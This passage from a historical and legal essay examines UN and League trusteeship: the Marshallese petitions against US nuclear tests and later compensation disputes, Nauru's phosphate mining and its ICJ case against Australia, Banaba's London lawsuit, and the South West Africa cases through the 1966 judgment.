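
### The petition of 1954

More than 100 Marshallese signed a petition dated 20 April 1954, which the UN recorded on 6 May. They wrote that they feared both the weapons and the growing number of people removed from their land, which they called "the very life of the people". They asked for all tests in the area to stop immediately or, if the tests were absolutely necessary, for every possible precaution.

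The last Castle test went ahead the following week. In July the American representative told the Trusteeship Council that everyone exposed was "now restored to health" and that no other place under American jurisdiction would have been less dangerous. The United States also assured the Council that nobody would be permanently displaced. By then the people of Bikini had been away for eight years, and visiting missions could not see the atoll because it was closed.

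India and the Soviet Union opposed further testing. The Council's majority left the United States to judge whether more tests were necessary, but recommended that, if so, it take precautions so that no inhabitants were "again endangered". This granted the petitioners' second request and denied their first.

A second petition in 1956 had the same result. The United States replied that stopping the tests was "not yet possible", the Council reaffirmed its earlier resolution, and about 50 more tests followed. The United States had no veto in the Trusteeship Council but won because most members accepted its assurances, so a different voting rule would not by itself have stopped the tests. Access to the General Assembly would have given the petitioners more allies and publicity, but the Meru case suggests it might not have changed the outcome.

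### The argument over lawfulness

In 1955 the *Yale Law Journal* published two opposing articles on whether the tests were lawful. In "The Hydrogen Bomb Experiments and International Law", Emanuel Margolis argued that they were unlawful. The United States had declared danger zones across vast areas of the Pacific, which interfered with other nations' freedom to sail and fish, and fallout had injured people outside the test site. Margolis also argued that the tests violated the trustee's duty to protect the inhabitants' health and land.

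Myres McDougal, a Yale law professor, and Norbert Schlei replied in "The Hydrogen Bomb Tests in Perspective" that the law of the sea had never been a set of absolute prohibitions. States had long closed parts of the ocean temporarily for naval exercises and gunnery, and other states accepted this when it was reasonable. In their view, the tests were also reasonable, because they were brief, took place in a remote area and helped to defend the non-communist world. They added that the Charter had created strategic areas for security.

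Two facts supported McDougal and Schlei's view of the trusteeship. The Security Council had approved the agreement less than a year after the widely publicized Bikini tests of 1946, so its members could hardly have thought that the United States wanted the islands only for harbours and airfields. During the debate, the American representative had also said that security must be the overriding consideration in a strategic area.

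But the wording of the agreement favours Margolis. Article 5 lists bases, fortifications, armed forces and local volunteers, but not weapons tests. Article 6, which protects land and health, has no exception for security. Article 7 guarantees free speech and movement "subject only to the requirements of public order and security", and Article 8 puts a similar limit on equal trade. Since the drafters wrote a security exception into these two articles, it is hard to argue that they also meant it to apply to Article 6.

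McDougal and Schlei's test of reasonableness is also more persuasive for the high seas, where several states use the same waters and someone has to balance their interests, than for the atolls. On the atolls, the United States was weighing the safety of its allies and its own people against the health of a few thousand islanders whom it had promised to protect. A trustee that may count the benefit to everyone else will almost always decide against so small a group.

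No court decided the question. Bravo's fallout had also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and one died that September. In January 1955, within a year of the test, the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. The Rongelapese had no government except the United States to press their claim, and Congress did not approve compensation for them, of $950,000, until 1964.

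### The settlement of 1986

The Marshall Islands left American rule through a Compact of Free Association, as Palau later did. The Compact came into force on 21 October 1986, though the Security Council did not formally end the trusteeship there until December 1990. In section 177 the United States "accepts the responsibility for compensation" for loss and damage from the tests. A separate agreement under that section set out the terms:

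1. The United States provided a trust fund of $150 million.
2. The Marshall Islands established a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide individual and community claims.
3. The agreement was the "full settlement of all claims, past, present and future", and the Marshallese could no longer sue the United States over the tests.
4. The Marshall Islands could ask Congress for more money if new damage came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified earlier and that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". Congress did not have to agree.

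The Tribunal assessed more than $2.3 billion in damages for personal injuries and for harm to Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utirik. The original fund would have covered less than 7 percent of that amount even if all of it had gone to claimants. The Tribunal paid claims in proportion to the money available. Most personal-injury claimants received a large part of their awards, but payments for property damage came to less than 1 percent of the amounts awarded. According to OHCHR, no claimant has received full compensation, and the Tribunal made no awards for claims from other atolls.

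Whether the United States owes the full $2.3 billion depends partly on whether islanders should get the protection an American community would get during a cleanup. The Tribunal based cleanup costs on a radiation limit of 15 millirem a year, which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends while a contaminated site in the United States is being cleaned up. The US Department of Energy applies a limit of 100 millirem in the Marshall Islands. Meeting the stricter limit costs much more, so using it made the awards larger.

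The Marshallese have found no way to collect the rest. American courts dismissed lawsuits over property in 1987 and 2009 for lack of jurisdiction, citing the settlement. In 2000 the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more money, based on newly declassified documents and advances in radiation science. The State Department concluded in 2004 that the request did not meet the agreement's conditions, and Congress has not acted on it.

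The two governments signed a renewed Compact in October 2023, and its main agreements came into force on 1 May 2024. They provide about $2.3 billion in economic assistance over 20 years. This is general aid to the country and does not pay the Tribunal's awards, although the two amounts are close. The agreements leave the 1986 settlement unchanged. The grants include $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million to make it easier to use documents the United States has already provided.

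### Was the settlement final?

The United States maintains that it has settled every claim. Reuters' *UN urges more US action on Marshall Islands nuclear legacy* reports that the United States says it has given the affected communities more than $600 million. An earlier American figure, which includes payments made before the Compact, was $850 million. The agreement's wording supports the American view, and Marshallese voters approved the Compact in a 1983 plebiscite, with about 58 percent in favor. A settlement is also worth much less to the party paying if the other side can reopen it whenever it learns something new.

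The Marshallese respond that they settled without knowing how much damage the tests had done, while the US government, with which they were negotiating, controlled the evidence. They were also still under US authority when they signed. Tony deBrum, a Marshallese leader who campaigned on the issue for decades, said that "there can be no closure without full disclosure". American officials have declassified thousands of documents, but some are heavily redacted, and a US study estimated that between 40 and 80 million pages remained to be reviewed.

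OHCHR takes a similar view of the 1986 settlement. It cites the International Court's 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain separated from Mauritius in 1965. The Court doubted that Mauritius, as a British colony, could make a real international agreement with Britain. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since the Marshallese voted on the Compact and Mauritians never voted on the separation.

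Private trust law suggests a more precise test. An English court can set aside a deal in which a beneficiary releases a trustee from liability if the trustee withheld important facts. Independent advice helps the trustee's case, and the Marshallese had their own lawyers, but advice is worth less if the lawyers cannot see the documents. By this standard the plebiscite does not settle the matter. What American officials knew in 1983 and had not disclosed is more important, and nobody outside the US government can fully establish that until the records are open.

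### The United Nations returns to its trust territory

The UN helped supervise the Marshall Islands during the tests, and its human rights bodies have examined the damage since 2012. That year an independent UN expert visited the islands and reported on the tests. In 2022 the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, encouraged the UN to help the Marshall Islands deal with the tests' legacy and asked for a full report. The resolution passed without a vote. It did not demand reparations, as Islands Business' *Marshall Islands to receive UN support over nuclear legacy* noted.

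The 2024 report that followed recommended that the United States release its records and consider a formal apology and funding for full reparation. It also proposed a truth commission to examine, among other things, whether the exposure was accidental, negligent or intentional. The report recounted the Trusteeship Council's decisions of 1954 and 1956 but did not recommend that the UN acknowledge its part in them.

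A second report, which the human rights office presented in Geneva on 1 October 2026, did address the UN's role. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) says the report called for reparations, the release of classified records and an acknowledgement from the UN body that had let the tests continue. David Anitok, a Marshallese senator, told the Council that UN trusteeship had failed his people, according to Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires américains* (2026). The United States was absent because it had withdrawn from the Council's work the year before.

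On 7 October the Human Rights Council adopted another resolution by consensus, as PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reports. Samoa, a former trust territory, introduced it for a group of Pacific states. Its ambassador, Nella Pepe Tavita-Levy, said that the Marshallese had not asked for trusteeship or the tests, and that the UN still had a duty to them. The resolution asked the UN human rights office to continue its technical help, but the Council cannot order compensation.

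## Who owned the wealth: phosphate on Nauru

Nauru, a coral island of about 21 square kilometres in the central Pacific, once had some of the richest phosphate deposits in the world. Farmers use phosphate as fertilizer, and much of the soil in Australia and New Zealand is poor in it. Nauru became a Class C mandate in 1920 and a trust territory in 1947. Under both systems Britain, Australia and New Zealand had a duty to govern it for the Nauruans' benefit. The three governments also controlled the board that mined the island and sold the phosphate to their own farmers at cost.

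### The agreement of 1919

According to Cait Storr's *Nauru* (2017), a doctoral thesis on the island's legal history, Nauruan families owned the land under German rule, the German state owned the phosphate, and the Pacific Phosphate Company had the exclusive right to mine it. Australian forces occupied the island in 1914. At the Paris peace conference, Hughes claimed the island for Australia, William Massey claimed a share for New Zealand, and Lord Milner wanted it under British administration.

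They settled the dispute by sharing the phosphate. Lloyd George, Hughes and Massey signed the Nauru Island Agreement on 2 July 1919, seventeen months before the League Council issued the mandate. The text, a schedule to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Nauru Island Agreement Act 1919*, has these main terms:

- A board of three Commissioners, one from each government, took title to the phosphate and to the land used for mining it.
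- Britain and Australia were each entitled to 42 percent of the output and New Zealand to 16 percent, for use on their own farms.
- The price covered the costs of mining, management and administering the island, plus interest and the repayment of capital.
- The Commissioners could sell to other countries only if all three agreed. They held any surplus "in trust for the three Governments".
- No government could interfere in the running of the business.

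The agreement uses the word "trust" only there, and the beneficiaries are the governments. It does not mention the League or any payment to Nauruan landowners. It converts the rights of "any person" in the deposits and the mining land into a claim for compensation, but the administration kept treating Nauruans as owners who leased their land to the Commissioners.

*Nauru Island*, a New Zealand newspaper report from August 1919, counted the agreement among Massey's most important achievements at the conference. In the House of Commons the following June, William Ormsby-Gore, who later joined the Permanent Mandates Commission, argued that the three governments had no authority to dispose of the island until the League granted a mandate. He also said that a government monopoly contradicted the principle of trusteeship. The Commons approved the agreement by 218 votes to 57.

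The governments then paid the company £3.5 million for its rights on Nauru and on nearby Ocean Island, now called Banaba. Storr points out that the company had held a right to mine, but the sale contract transferred its "right title and interests" in the deposits. If the company had never owned the phosphate, it could not sell ownership of it. The Commissioners nevertheless behaved as owners for almost fifty years.

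### What the Nauruans received

Under German rule, landowners received a royalty of a halfpenny a ton. Australia, which ran the administration for all three governments, raised the royalty to threepence in 1921, of which twopence went to the landowner and a penny to a fund that the Administrator held for Nauruans generally. By 1948 the total was thirteen pence, part of which went into another fund for use after the phosphate ran out. Australia told the United Nations that it set royalties according to the Nauruans' needs because, under the monopoly, there was no market price to base them on.

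The administration's 1948 report assumed an annual output of one million tons. That figure is enough to calculate what a year's mining was worth to the Nauruans and how small a discount would have saved the buyers the same amount.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total royalty | 1,000,000 tons at 13 pence | about £54,200 |
| Buyers' saving for each shilling that the price was below the market price | 1,000,000 tons at 12 pence | £50,000 |
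| Discount at which buyers gained as much as Nauruans received | Equal to the royalty | 13 pence a ton |

The calculation does not show the actual gap between the Commissioners' price and the world price. The Trusteeship Council could not easily check that gap because it had limited access to the Commissioners' accounts. But Australia's claim that no market price could be calculated was weak, because the United States, Morocco and French Polynesia also had producers exporting phosphate, and in 1966 Australia itself offered the Nauruans a royalty based on a world price. In 2018, Storr called the royalties "grossly undervalued".

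Before the Second World War, miners had taken 11 million tons of phosphate from 459 acres, or about 24,000 tons an acre, and left the land as waste ground. At the 1948 rate, the royalty on that amount came to about £1,300 an acre, only part of which went directly to the owner.

A. H. Charteris, a law professor at Sydney, defended the arrangement in the 1920s. He argued that a Class C mandate did not prohibit a monopoly and that the Nauruans were getting more than Germany had paid them. He was right on both points. The Commissioners could also say that they sold the phosphate at cost, but this passed the profit to the farmers who bought it. A court would probably find a private trustee in breach of his duties if he sold the trust's goods cheaply to his own family and gave the beneficiary what he thought she needed.

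The trust also cost the three governments very little. Phosphate sales paid for the administration, including the police, the hospital and the Administrator's salary. The Nauruans' royalty fund helped pay for their schools.

### What the League and the United Nations asked

Nobody officially sent the 1919 agreement to the League. When the Mandates Commission took up the subject in 1922, it feared that so much wealth and so few inhabitants might tempt the mandatory to put mining before the people's interests. It also noted that the Administrator depended on phosphate money but had no authority over the phosphate business.

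Sir Joseph Cook, representing the three governments, answered that the Commissioners had merely replaced a private monopoly with a public one. He said there could be no conflict of interest because Nauruans lived on the coast and the phosphate lay in the interior, which was neither inhabited nor productive. The Commission obtained this explanation and annual reports. In 1923 the three governments amended the agreement to make the Administrator's ordinances subject to approval by the government that appointed him, but the Commissioners kept control of the phosphate.

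Cook's account of the interior went largely unchallenged for decades. In 1957 Hammer DeRoburt, the Nauruans' elected Head Chief, wrote to the Commissioners that his people had got half their normal food from the interior, including pandanus fruit and almonds, as well as preserved food for droughts and timber for houses. "You removed his and his posterity their means of living," he wrote of the Nauruan landowner.

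DeRoburt had attended a technical college in Geelong, Australia, under a 1930s scheme that the Nauruans' own royalty fund paid for. Trustees were supposed to prepare people to govern themselves, but Thomas Lodge, then the British Commissioner, had worried that educating Nauruans would cause unrest and threaten Britain's interest in the phosphate. The administration cut the scheme back in 1937, officially because the island offered few uses for such an education. Lodge's fear was well founded, since several of the Geelong students later led the demands for self-government.

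At first the United Nations was not much more demanding than the League had been. In 1949 the General Assembly praised Nauru's "excellent financial situation", but worried that it could not properly examine the finances of such territories. In 1951 Australia created an elected Nauru Local Government Council, but the Administrator could overrule it. The Trusteeship Council kept asking about royalties and political progress, and Australia reported small improvements in both. A visiting mission in 1953 concluded that the Nauruans could never form a state and would have to move once the phosphate was gone.

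### Refusing to move

Australia had the same expectation. In the early 1960s it offered to resettle the whole population, and by 1963 the two sides were discussing Curtis Island, off the coast of Queensland. The Nauruans would have become Australian citizens with their own local council, but they wanted sovereignty over the island. Australia would not grant it, and in 1964 the Nauruans refused to go.

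The offer had some merit, since the Nauruans had accepted that they would probably have to leave, and Australia was offering land and citizenship at a time when it still kept out most non-European immigrants. But DeRoburt had told the Trusteeship Council in 1962 that his people wanted to remain a distinct community and control their own affairs. An earlier version of the plan, from 1960, would also have left the Commissioners in control of Nauru after its people had gone.

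The Nauruans then asked for independence on Nauru itself, ownership of the phosphate, and restoration of the mined land at the three governments' expense. They also asked the Commissioners to slow the mining while talks continued, but the Commissioners planned to speed it up, arguing that this would increase royalties. In 1948 the administration had expected the deposits to last at least another 70 years. According to the International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), DeRoburt told a UN committee in December 1967 that they would last about 25 years.

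In December 1966 the General Assembly supported the Nauruans on all three demands. It called for independence by 31 January 1968, the anniversary of the return of Nauruans whom Japan had deported during the war. It also asked Australia to restore the island "irrespective of the cost". Storr thinks this resolution made Australia's position politically untenable. New Zealand had already come to accept independence, so the three governments administering Nauru were not united. Still, the UN had helped the Nauruans obtain far more than the League ever had.

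Under an agreement of 14 November 1967, the Nauruans took over the industry and bought the Commissioners' plant on the island for A$21 million. The phosphate price under the 1919 agreement had included a charge for repaying capital, so phosphate sales had probably already paid for some of the plant. The Nauruans had to keep supplying the three countries at an agreed price for at least three years. Nauru became independent on the chosen day.

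The new state owned the remaining phosphate but was also left with the mined land. Workers had dug the phosphate out from between coral limestone pinnacles several metres high, leaving ground that was too rough to farm or build on and difficult to walk across. Australian-appointed experts reported in 1966 that restoring the land was technically feasible but too expensive to be practicable, and the three governments refused to pay for it.

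### Nauru sues Australia

In December 1986 Nauru appointed a commission of inquiry under Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan law professor and former judge. It found the three governments responsible for restoring the land mined before 1 July 1967, when the Nauruans began to receive the net proceeds of sales. In his book *Nauru: Environmental Damage under International Trusteeship* (1992), Weeramantry argued that governments that had benefited from the phosphate as trustees also had a duty to repair the land. The commission assembled the evidence for a case, but its findings were not those of a neutral court, because Nauru was a party to the dispute.

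Nauru brought that case on 19 May 1989, which it could do only because it was now a state. It accused Australia of breaking the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreement and of violating the Nauruans' right to their natural wealth, and it asked for reparation. Australia argued that the Court should not hear the claim, and the judges ruled on its objections on 26 June 1992.

Australia claimed that the Nauruans had given up any right to restoration in the 1967 agreement, which it called a complete settlement. The agreement does not mention restoration, but the records of the negotiations do. In April 1967 the three governments proposed a clause stating that the financial terms covered restoration. In May they asked whether the Nauruans would still press their claim, and learned that the Nauruans would. The final text did not include the clause. The Court found, by twelve votes to one, that the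 Nauruans had not waived their claim.

Australia's second main objection was that the United Nations had ended the trusteeship without reserving any claim, which freed the trustee from further responsibility. The Court accepted that the end of a trusteeship might raise doubts about later claims, but it decided the objection on the facts of this case and left the general question open. DeRoburt had told the Trusteeship Council in November 1967 that Nauru would go on seeking "a just settlement", and India's delegate had mentioned the disagreement in the General Assembly's Fourth Committee. Because everyone knew that the dispute was still open when the Assembly voted to end the trust, the Court found that the vote had not cancelled Nauru's rights. It rejected this objection by twelve to one as well. Under this reasoning, a people that had left trusteeship without putting its complaint on record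 would have a weaker case.

The closest vote, nine to four, was on Australia's objection that Britain and New Zealand were absent from the case. The three states had jointly been the administering authority, and Australia argued that the Court could not judge one without judging all. In 1954 the Court had refused to decide who should receive some Albanian gold because it would first have had to decide whether Albania, which was absent, had wronged Italy. The Court held that Nauru's case was different because it could rule on Australia, which had appointed every Administrator and run the island in practice, without first ruling on Britain or New Zealand.

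Australia replied that the judges would in effect be deciding all three governments' cases at the same time. This was its best argument, because a finding that the joint authority had broken the trust would have embarrassed the other two governments, even though it would not have bound them. But if Australia had been right, states could have avoided being sued by governing a territory together and having one of them stay out of court.

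The judges also rejected objections about delay and bad faith, but they unanimously excluded a claim that Nauru had added after filing the case, for a share of the Commissioners' overseas assets. The three governments had divided these assets among themselves in 1987. Australia's foreign minister told Nauru that year that the assets did not come from its phosphate, but in court Australia conceded that some of them might have.

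### The settlement and what it left open

Australia settled the case in August 1993, before any judgment on whether it had broken the trust. Without accepting liability, it agreed to pay A$107 million, with A$57 million due within about a year and the rest over twenty years for rehabilitation and development. Nauru dropped the case and gave up its claims against Australia, Britain and New Zealand. Britain and New Zealand later paid Australia A$12 million each towards the settlement.

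In 1966 the Nauruans cited an estimate of A$91 million for restoring the land. Australian prices rose about sevenfold between then and 1993, so after inflation the settlement was worth roughly a sixth of that estimate. Still, the three governments had offered nothing before the Court agreed to hear the case.

The settlement left open whether a trustee that mines a territory has a legal duty to repair it, and whether setting royalties according to the Nauruans' needs had been a breach of trust. The Court had also postponed deciding whether Australia would owe the full cost or only a share. No one decided whether to judge mining in the 1920s by the legal standards of that decade or those of the 1960s, when peoples' rights over their natural resources had much wider support.

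Nauru has since restored only a small part of the mined area, and most of its people still live on the coastal strip. Phosphate made them very rich on paper for some years after independence, but the national trust fund lost most of its value through bad investments, borrowing and mismanagement. In her later book, *International Status in the Shadow of Empire* (2020), Storr argues that colonial administration produced the failures for which outsiders blame the republic. Her argument is strong on institutions, because the administration had kept the phosphate business outside public control for decades and the 1968 constitution did little to change this. But Nauruan leaders controlled the money for more than twenty years and could have written stricter rules.

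### Banaba and the trust in the higher sense

The same Commissioners mined Banaba, some 300 kilometres east of Nauru, but it was a British possession and never a mandate.

| | Nauru | Banaba |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supervision | League, then UN Trusteeship Council | Neither |
| Resettlement | People refused to leave in 1964 | Britain moved the survivors of Japanese occupation to Rabi, in Fiji, in 1945 |
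| Political outcome | Independent state in 1968 | Part of Kiribati from 1979, against the wishes of many Banabans |
| Payment without admission of liability | A$107 million | A$10 million |

The Banabans had no state to take their case to The Hague, so they sued in London. They complained that British officials had fixed their royalties too low while Britain was one of the buyers, and that the Commissioners had broken a promise to replant mined land with food trees. Sir Robert Megarry heard the case for more than 200 days and visited the island. His judgment, *Tito v Waddell (No 2)*, appeared in the law reports in 1977.

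Megarry distinguished two meanings of trust. A trust in the lower sense is an ordinary private trust, and a court can order the trustee to account for the property or give up his profits. A government that holds a trust in the higher sense answers for it only politically. The distinction came from *Kinloch v Secretary of State for India* (1882). Queen Victoria had granted war booty to the Secretary of State "in trust" for the troops. A soldier sued for his share, and the House of Lords held that the minister was only distributing the booty as the Crown's agent.

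On this reasoning, officials who fixed the Banabans' royalties were carrying out a public function. They might have done it badly, but they were not trustees whom a court could hold to account. The Banabans won their claim over the replanting promise but received only small damages, because Megarry did not base the award on the cost of replanting the land. He criticized the government's conduct and acknowledged that he could not put it right.

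Megarry had reason to be cautious, because if every official duty towards a population were an enforceable trust, judges could end up deciding a colony's taxes and land policy. But Britain both governed Banaba and part-owned the mining business there, and it took some of the phosphate. Private trust law treats this kind of conflict of interest most strictly. Megarry left the remedy to politics, and the Banabans had no vote in the British Parliament. Britain, Australia and New Zealand offered them the A$10 million in 1977, and they accepted it in 1981, after the mining had ended.

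## Who could enforce the trust: the South West Africa cases

Nauru could sue Australia only because it had become a state. The people of South West Africa were still under South African rule, so another government had to bring a case for them. Between 1950 and 1971 the International Court of Justice ruled on the territory six times. The 1962 and 1966 rulings came in a lawsuit that could have ended with a binding order to South Africa, but the judges dismissed it without deciding whether South Africa had mistreated the inhabitants.

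### South Africa refuses a trusteeship agreement

At the League's last Assembly, in April 1946, South Africa's delegate said that his government would treat the League's end as "in no way diminishing its obligations under the Mandate". Later that year South Africa asked the United Nations to approve its annexation of the territory. Its officials had consulted the African population, mostly through chiefs and without a ballot, and reported 208,850 people in favour and 33,520 against.

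In December 1946 the General Assembly refused to approve South Africa's annexation of the territory and invited it to propose a trusteeship agreement instead. The Assembly reasoned that the African inhabitants were not yet politically developed enough to express an opinion on annexation that it could recognize. Mandatories usually cited such unreadiness to justify staying in a territory, but here the UN cited it to reject annexation.

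South Africa never placed South West Africa under UN trusteeship. According to *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023), it first claimed in 1946 that the mandate had lapsed and that it owed the UN no new agreement. This was hard to reconcile with its delegate's statement to the League that April. South Africa sent the UN one report, for 1946, and announced in 1949 that it would send no more. The same year it gave the territory's white voters seats in its own parliament.

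### The opinions of 1950, 1955 and 1956

The Assembly then asked the Court for advice. The International Court of Justice's *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950) summarizes the answers. Apart from the ruling that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone, the main ones were these:

| Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Was the territory still under the mandate? | Yes | Unanimous |
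| Did South Africa still have to report and forward petitions, now to the UN? | Yes | 12 to 2 |
| Did the Charter oblige South Africa to place the territory under trusteeship? | No | 8 to 6 |

No text had transferred the League's supervision to the UN, so the majority had to infer the transfer. It reasoned that supervision was an essential part of the mandate and that the inhabitants needed it as much after 1946 as before. Article 80 of the Charter preserved the existing rights of peoples and states until a trusteeship agreement replaced them, and the Assembly had the power to discuss the subject. To protect South Africa, the Court added that the Assembly's supervision should not exceed the League's in degree and should follow the League Council's procedure as far as possible.

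On trusteeship, the majority relied on the Charter's wording, under which territories "may" enter the system by agreement. Some dissenting judges thought South Africa at least had to negotiate in good faith.

Sir Arnold McNair and John Read, the Canadian judge, voted against UN supervision because they found no legal act that had transferred that role from the League. But McNair thought one check on South Africa remained. The mandate had provided for annual reports to the League, which had ended, and for lawsuits by League members, which he wrote were still possible. In his view, every state that had belonged to the League when it dissolved still had a legal interest in how South Africa governed the territory.

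South Africa rejected the opinion, which it could do because advisory opinions are not binding. It offered to make an agreement with Britain, France and the United States, the remaining Allied powers, but would not report to the UN.

The Assembly accepted the 1950 opinion and set up a committee to supervise South West Africa without South Africa's help. The League Council had generally needed unanimity, including the mandatory's own vote, but the Assembly planned to decide by a two-thirds majority. South Africa argued that this would subject it to heavier supervision than before. The International Court of Justice unanimously approved the two-thirds rule in *Voting Procedure on Questions relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955). It held that the 1950 opinion's limit on supervision applied to how closely the UN supervised, not to how it voted, and that the Assembly could vote only as the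 Charter allowed.

The other question was whether the committee could hear petitioners in person, which the Permanent Mandates Commission had never officially done. The International Court of Justice ruled that it could, by eight votes to five, in *Admissibility of Hearings of Petitioners by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956). The League Council had never authorized hearings, but the majority reasoned that it had kept the power to do so and that the Assembly could use the same power. Hearings had also become more necessary because South Africa had stopped supplying reports or comments on petitions.

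South Africa's complaint about voting had some substance. AALCO, a legal body of Asian and African governments, summarizes an opinion by Jacobus van Wyk, a South African judge who later sat in the lawsuit. Van Wyk pointed out that the League had relied on independent experts and unanimous decisions, while the UN relied on government representatives and majority votes. But a unanimity rule would have let South Africa veto supervision of its own conduct.

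### Ethiopia and Liberia go to court

A lawsuit between states can produce a binding judgment. Article 7 of the mandate sent "any dispute whatever" between South Africa and another League member to the Permanent Court if negotiation failed, and the International Court had taken over that role. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa on 4 November 1960.

The applicants' main charge was that apartheid, South Africa's system of racial separation by law, violated the country's duty to "promote to the utmost" the inhabitants' well-being and social progress. Race determined where people in the territory could live and own land, what work they could do and whether they could vote. The applicants also accused South Africa of withholding reports and petitions. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966), they argued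 that South Africa could not change the mandate without the General Assembly's consent.

South Africa first objected that the Court could not hear the case. It argued that the mandate was no longer a treaty in force and that no state could be "another Member of the League" once the League had dissolved. It also argued that Ethiopia and Liberia had no interests of their own at stake, and that negotiation could still settle the matter. On 21 December 1962 the Court rejected these objections by eight votes to seven. The majority said that League members had a legal right or interest in the mandatory's observance of its duties towards the inhabitants, which seemed to settle whether the two states could complain about apartheid.

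The 1965 hearings took nearly a hundred sittings. South Africa called experts to testify that separate development suited groups with different cultures and prevented one from dominating another. The applicants stopped trying to prove that the policy was deliberately oppressive. They accepted South Africa's account of its laws and argued that allotting rights by race was unlawful whatever the motive. They no longer had to dispute hundreds of facts about a territory they could not visit, but the case now depended on whether a rule against allotting rights by race existed.

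### The reasoning of 1966

The judges never ruled on that question. On 18 July 1966 they divided seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to reject the claims. The argument in the International Court of Justice's *South West Africa Cases* (1966) runs as follows:

1. A mandate contained two kinds of provision. "Special interests" provisions gave League members something for themselves or their citizens, such as the right of missionaries to enter South West Africa, or equal trade in a Class B mandate. "Conduct" provisions governed how the mandatory treated the inhabitants and answered to the League.
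2. Ethiopia and Liberia complained only about conduct. Neither claimed that South Africa had turned away its missionaries.
3. A state can sue over a duty only if a legal text or rule gives that state a right to its performance. Humanitarian concern may inspire a rule, but it is not one.
4. The right to demand good conduct belonged to the League as an institution. The mandatory governed on the League's behalf and reported to its Council. A single member could take part in the League's debates but could not call the mandatory to account on its own.
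5. Article 7 did not add such a right. It named the court in which a member could defend rights that it already held under other provisions.
6. Ethiopia and Liberia therefore had no legal right or interest in their claims.

The majority thought it would have been odd for any one of some fifty League members to be able to obtain a binding order from the Court when the League Council itself could not impose a policy on a mandatory that voted against it. The judges also refused to recognize an *actio popularis*, a Roman-law action that any citizen could bring to defend a public interest. They held that international law had no such action and that a court could not invent one to fill a gap.

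The first four steps make a respectable argument. Most treaty duties in 1920 were owed between particular states, and the Covenant made the Council the supervisor. Article 7 is harder to reconcile with the majority's reading. In a Class C mandate, the missionary clause was almost the only provision that gave other members rights for their own citizens, so on that reading South Africa had agreed to take "any dispute whatever" to court mainly for the benefit of missionaries. The majority answered that much the same wording appeared in all the mandates, including those with trading rights, so it could be broader than the South West Africa mandate needed.

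The result also left the mandate's main duty unenforceable in court. Only states can be parties before the Court, so the League could have asked for an advisory opinion but could not have sued, and the inhabitants had no state to sue for them. If League members could not sue on their behalf either, nobody could obtain a binding judgment on how South Africa treated them. Greece, by contrast, had been able to take Britain to court in the 1920s over a businessman's concessions.

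Critics also asked why the Court had taken four more years to reach a point that its 1962 judgment, in AALCO's view, appeared to have settled. The majority replied that a ruling on whether a court may hear a case cannot decide whether the applicant has a right to win it. Courts normally make that distinction, but in 1962 the Court had relied on the same legal interest that it said in 1966 the applicants did not have.

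### Jessup and Tanaka

Philip Jessup, the American judge, called the judgment "completely unfounded in law". He argued that states had long held legal interests in matters that did not affect their own property or citizens. The minorities treaties of 1919 let members of the League Council go to court over a state's treatment of its own people. Under the constitution of the International Labour Organization, a member could complain that another was breaking a labour convention, even if none of the complainant's workers had suffered.

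Jessup also denied that he was letting any state sue over any injustice, since South Africa had accepted a particular clause that only League members could use. This addresses the majority's worry about an *actio popularis*, because a right granted by a treaty is not a general right to sue in the public interest. It is a weaker answer to the worry about fifty possible plaintiffs, because Article 7 would still have let each member sue.

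Kotaro Tanaka of Japan agreed that a state could have a legal interest in humane government and went on to consider apartheid itself. He wrote that equality does not require governments to treat everyone identically. A state may give a linguistic minority its own schools, for example, if the difference is reasonable and the minority can still use other schools. But in his view, race alone does not justify unequal rights, even if the ruler has good intentions. *South West Africa Cases (Ethiopia v South Africa) (Liberia v South Africa)*, a case note, quotes his conclusion that non-discrimination on the basis of race "has become a rule of customary international law".

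Customary law comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Tanaka relied partly on the General Assembly's many resolutions against apartheid, none of which was binding on its own. His critics could say that he was treating an accumulation of recommendations as law. Jessup used the resolutions more cautiously, as evidence of the standard a court should use to judge whether South Africa had met its duty to promote the inhabitants' welfare. His argument was safer because the mandate already contained that duty, and the judges only had to decide what it meant in the 1960s.

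### How the bench changed

Ten judges voted in both 1962 and 1966, and none of them changed sides. *The World Court The Implications of the S.-West Africa Judgment*, a newspaper article from July 1966, reported that six of the seven judges who rejected the claims had voted in 1962 against hearing the case. The result changed because other judges had left, died or not taken part. The parties appointed two of the judges below, Mbanefo and van Wyk, as ad hoc judges for this case alone.

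| Judges | Vote in 1962 | Vote in 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Jessup, Koo, Koretsky, Mbanefo | For the applicants | For the applicants |
| Fitzmaurice, Morelli, Spender, Spiropoulos, van Wyk, Winiarski | Against | Against |
| Alfaro, Moreno Quintana | For the applicants | Terms had ended |
| Badawi | For the applicants | Had died in 1965 |
| Bustamante y Rivero | For the applicants | Absent through illness |
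| Basdevant | Against | Term had ended |
| Tanaka | Did not take part | For the applicants |
| Forster, Padilla Nervo | Not yet on the Court | For the applicants |
| Gros | Not yet on the Court | Against |
| Zafrulla Khan | Between two terms on the Court | Did not take part |
| **Total** | **8 to 7 for the applicants** | **7 to 7, then Spender's casting vote against** |

Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan did not take part because Spender told him that he should not sit. The applicants had chosen Khan as their ad hoc judge between his two terms on the Court. This was a real ground for concern, though Khan did not think it disqualified him. If Badawi had lived or Bustamante had recovered, Ethiopia and Liberia would probably have won on this point.

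Judge Padilla Nervo wrote in his dissenting opinion that the decision rested on "a technical or statutory majority". The Court's Statute gave Spender the casting vote, so the judgment was valid. But it carried limited weight as a statement of the law because half the judges present had rejected it.

### The General Assembly ends the mandate

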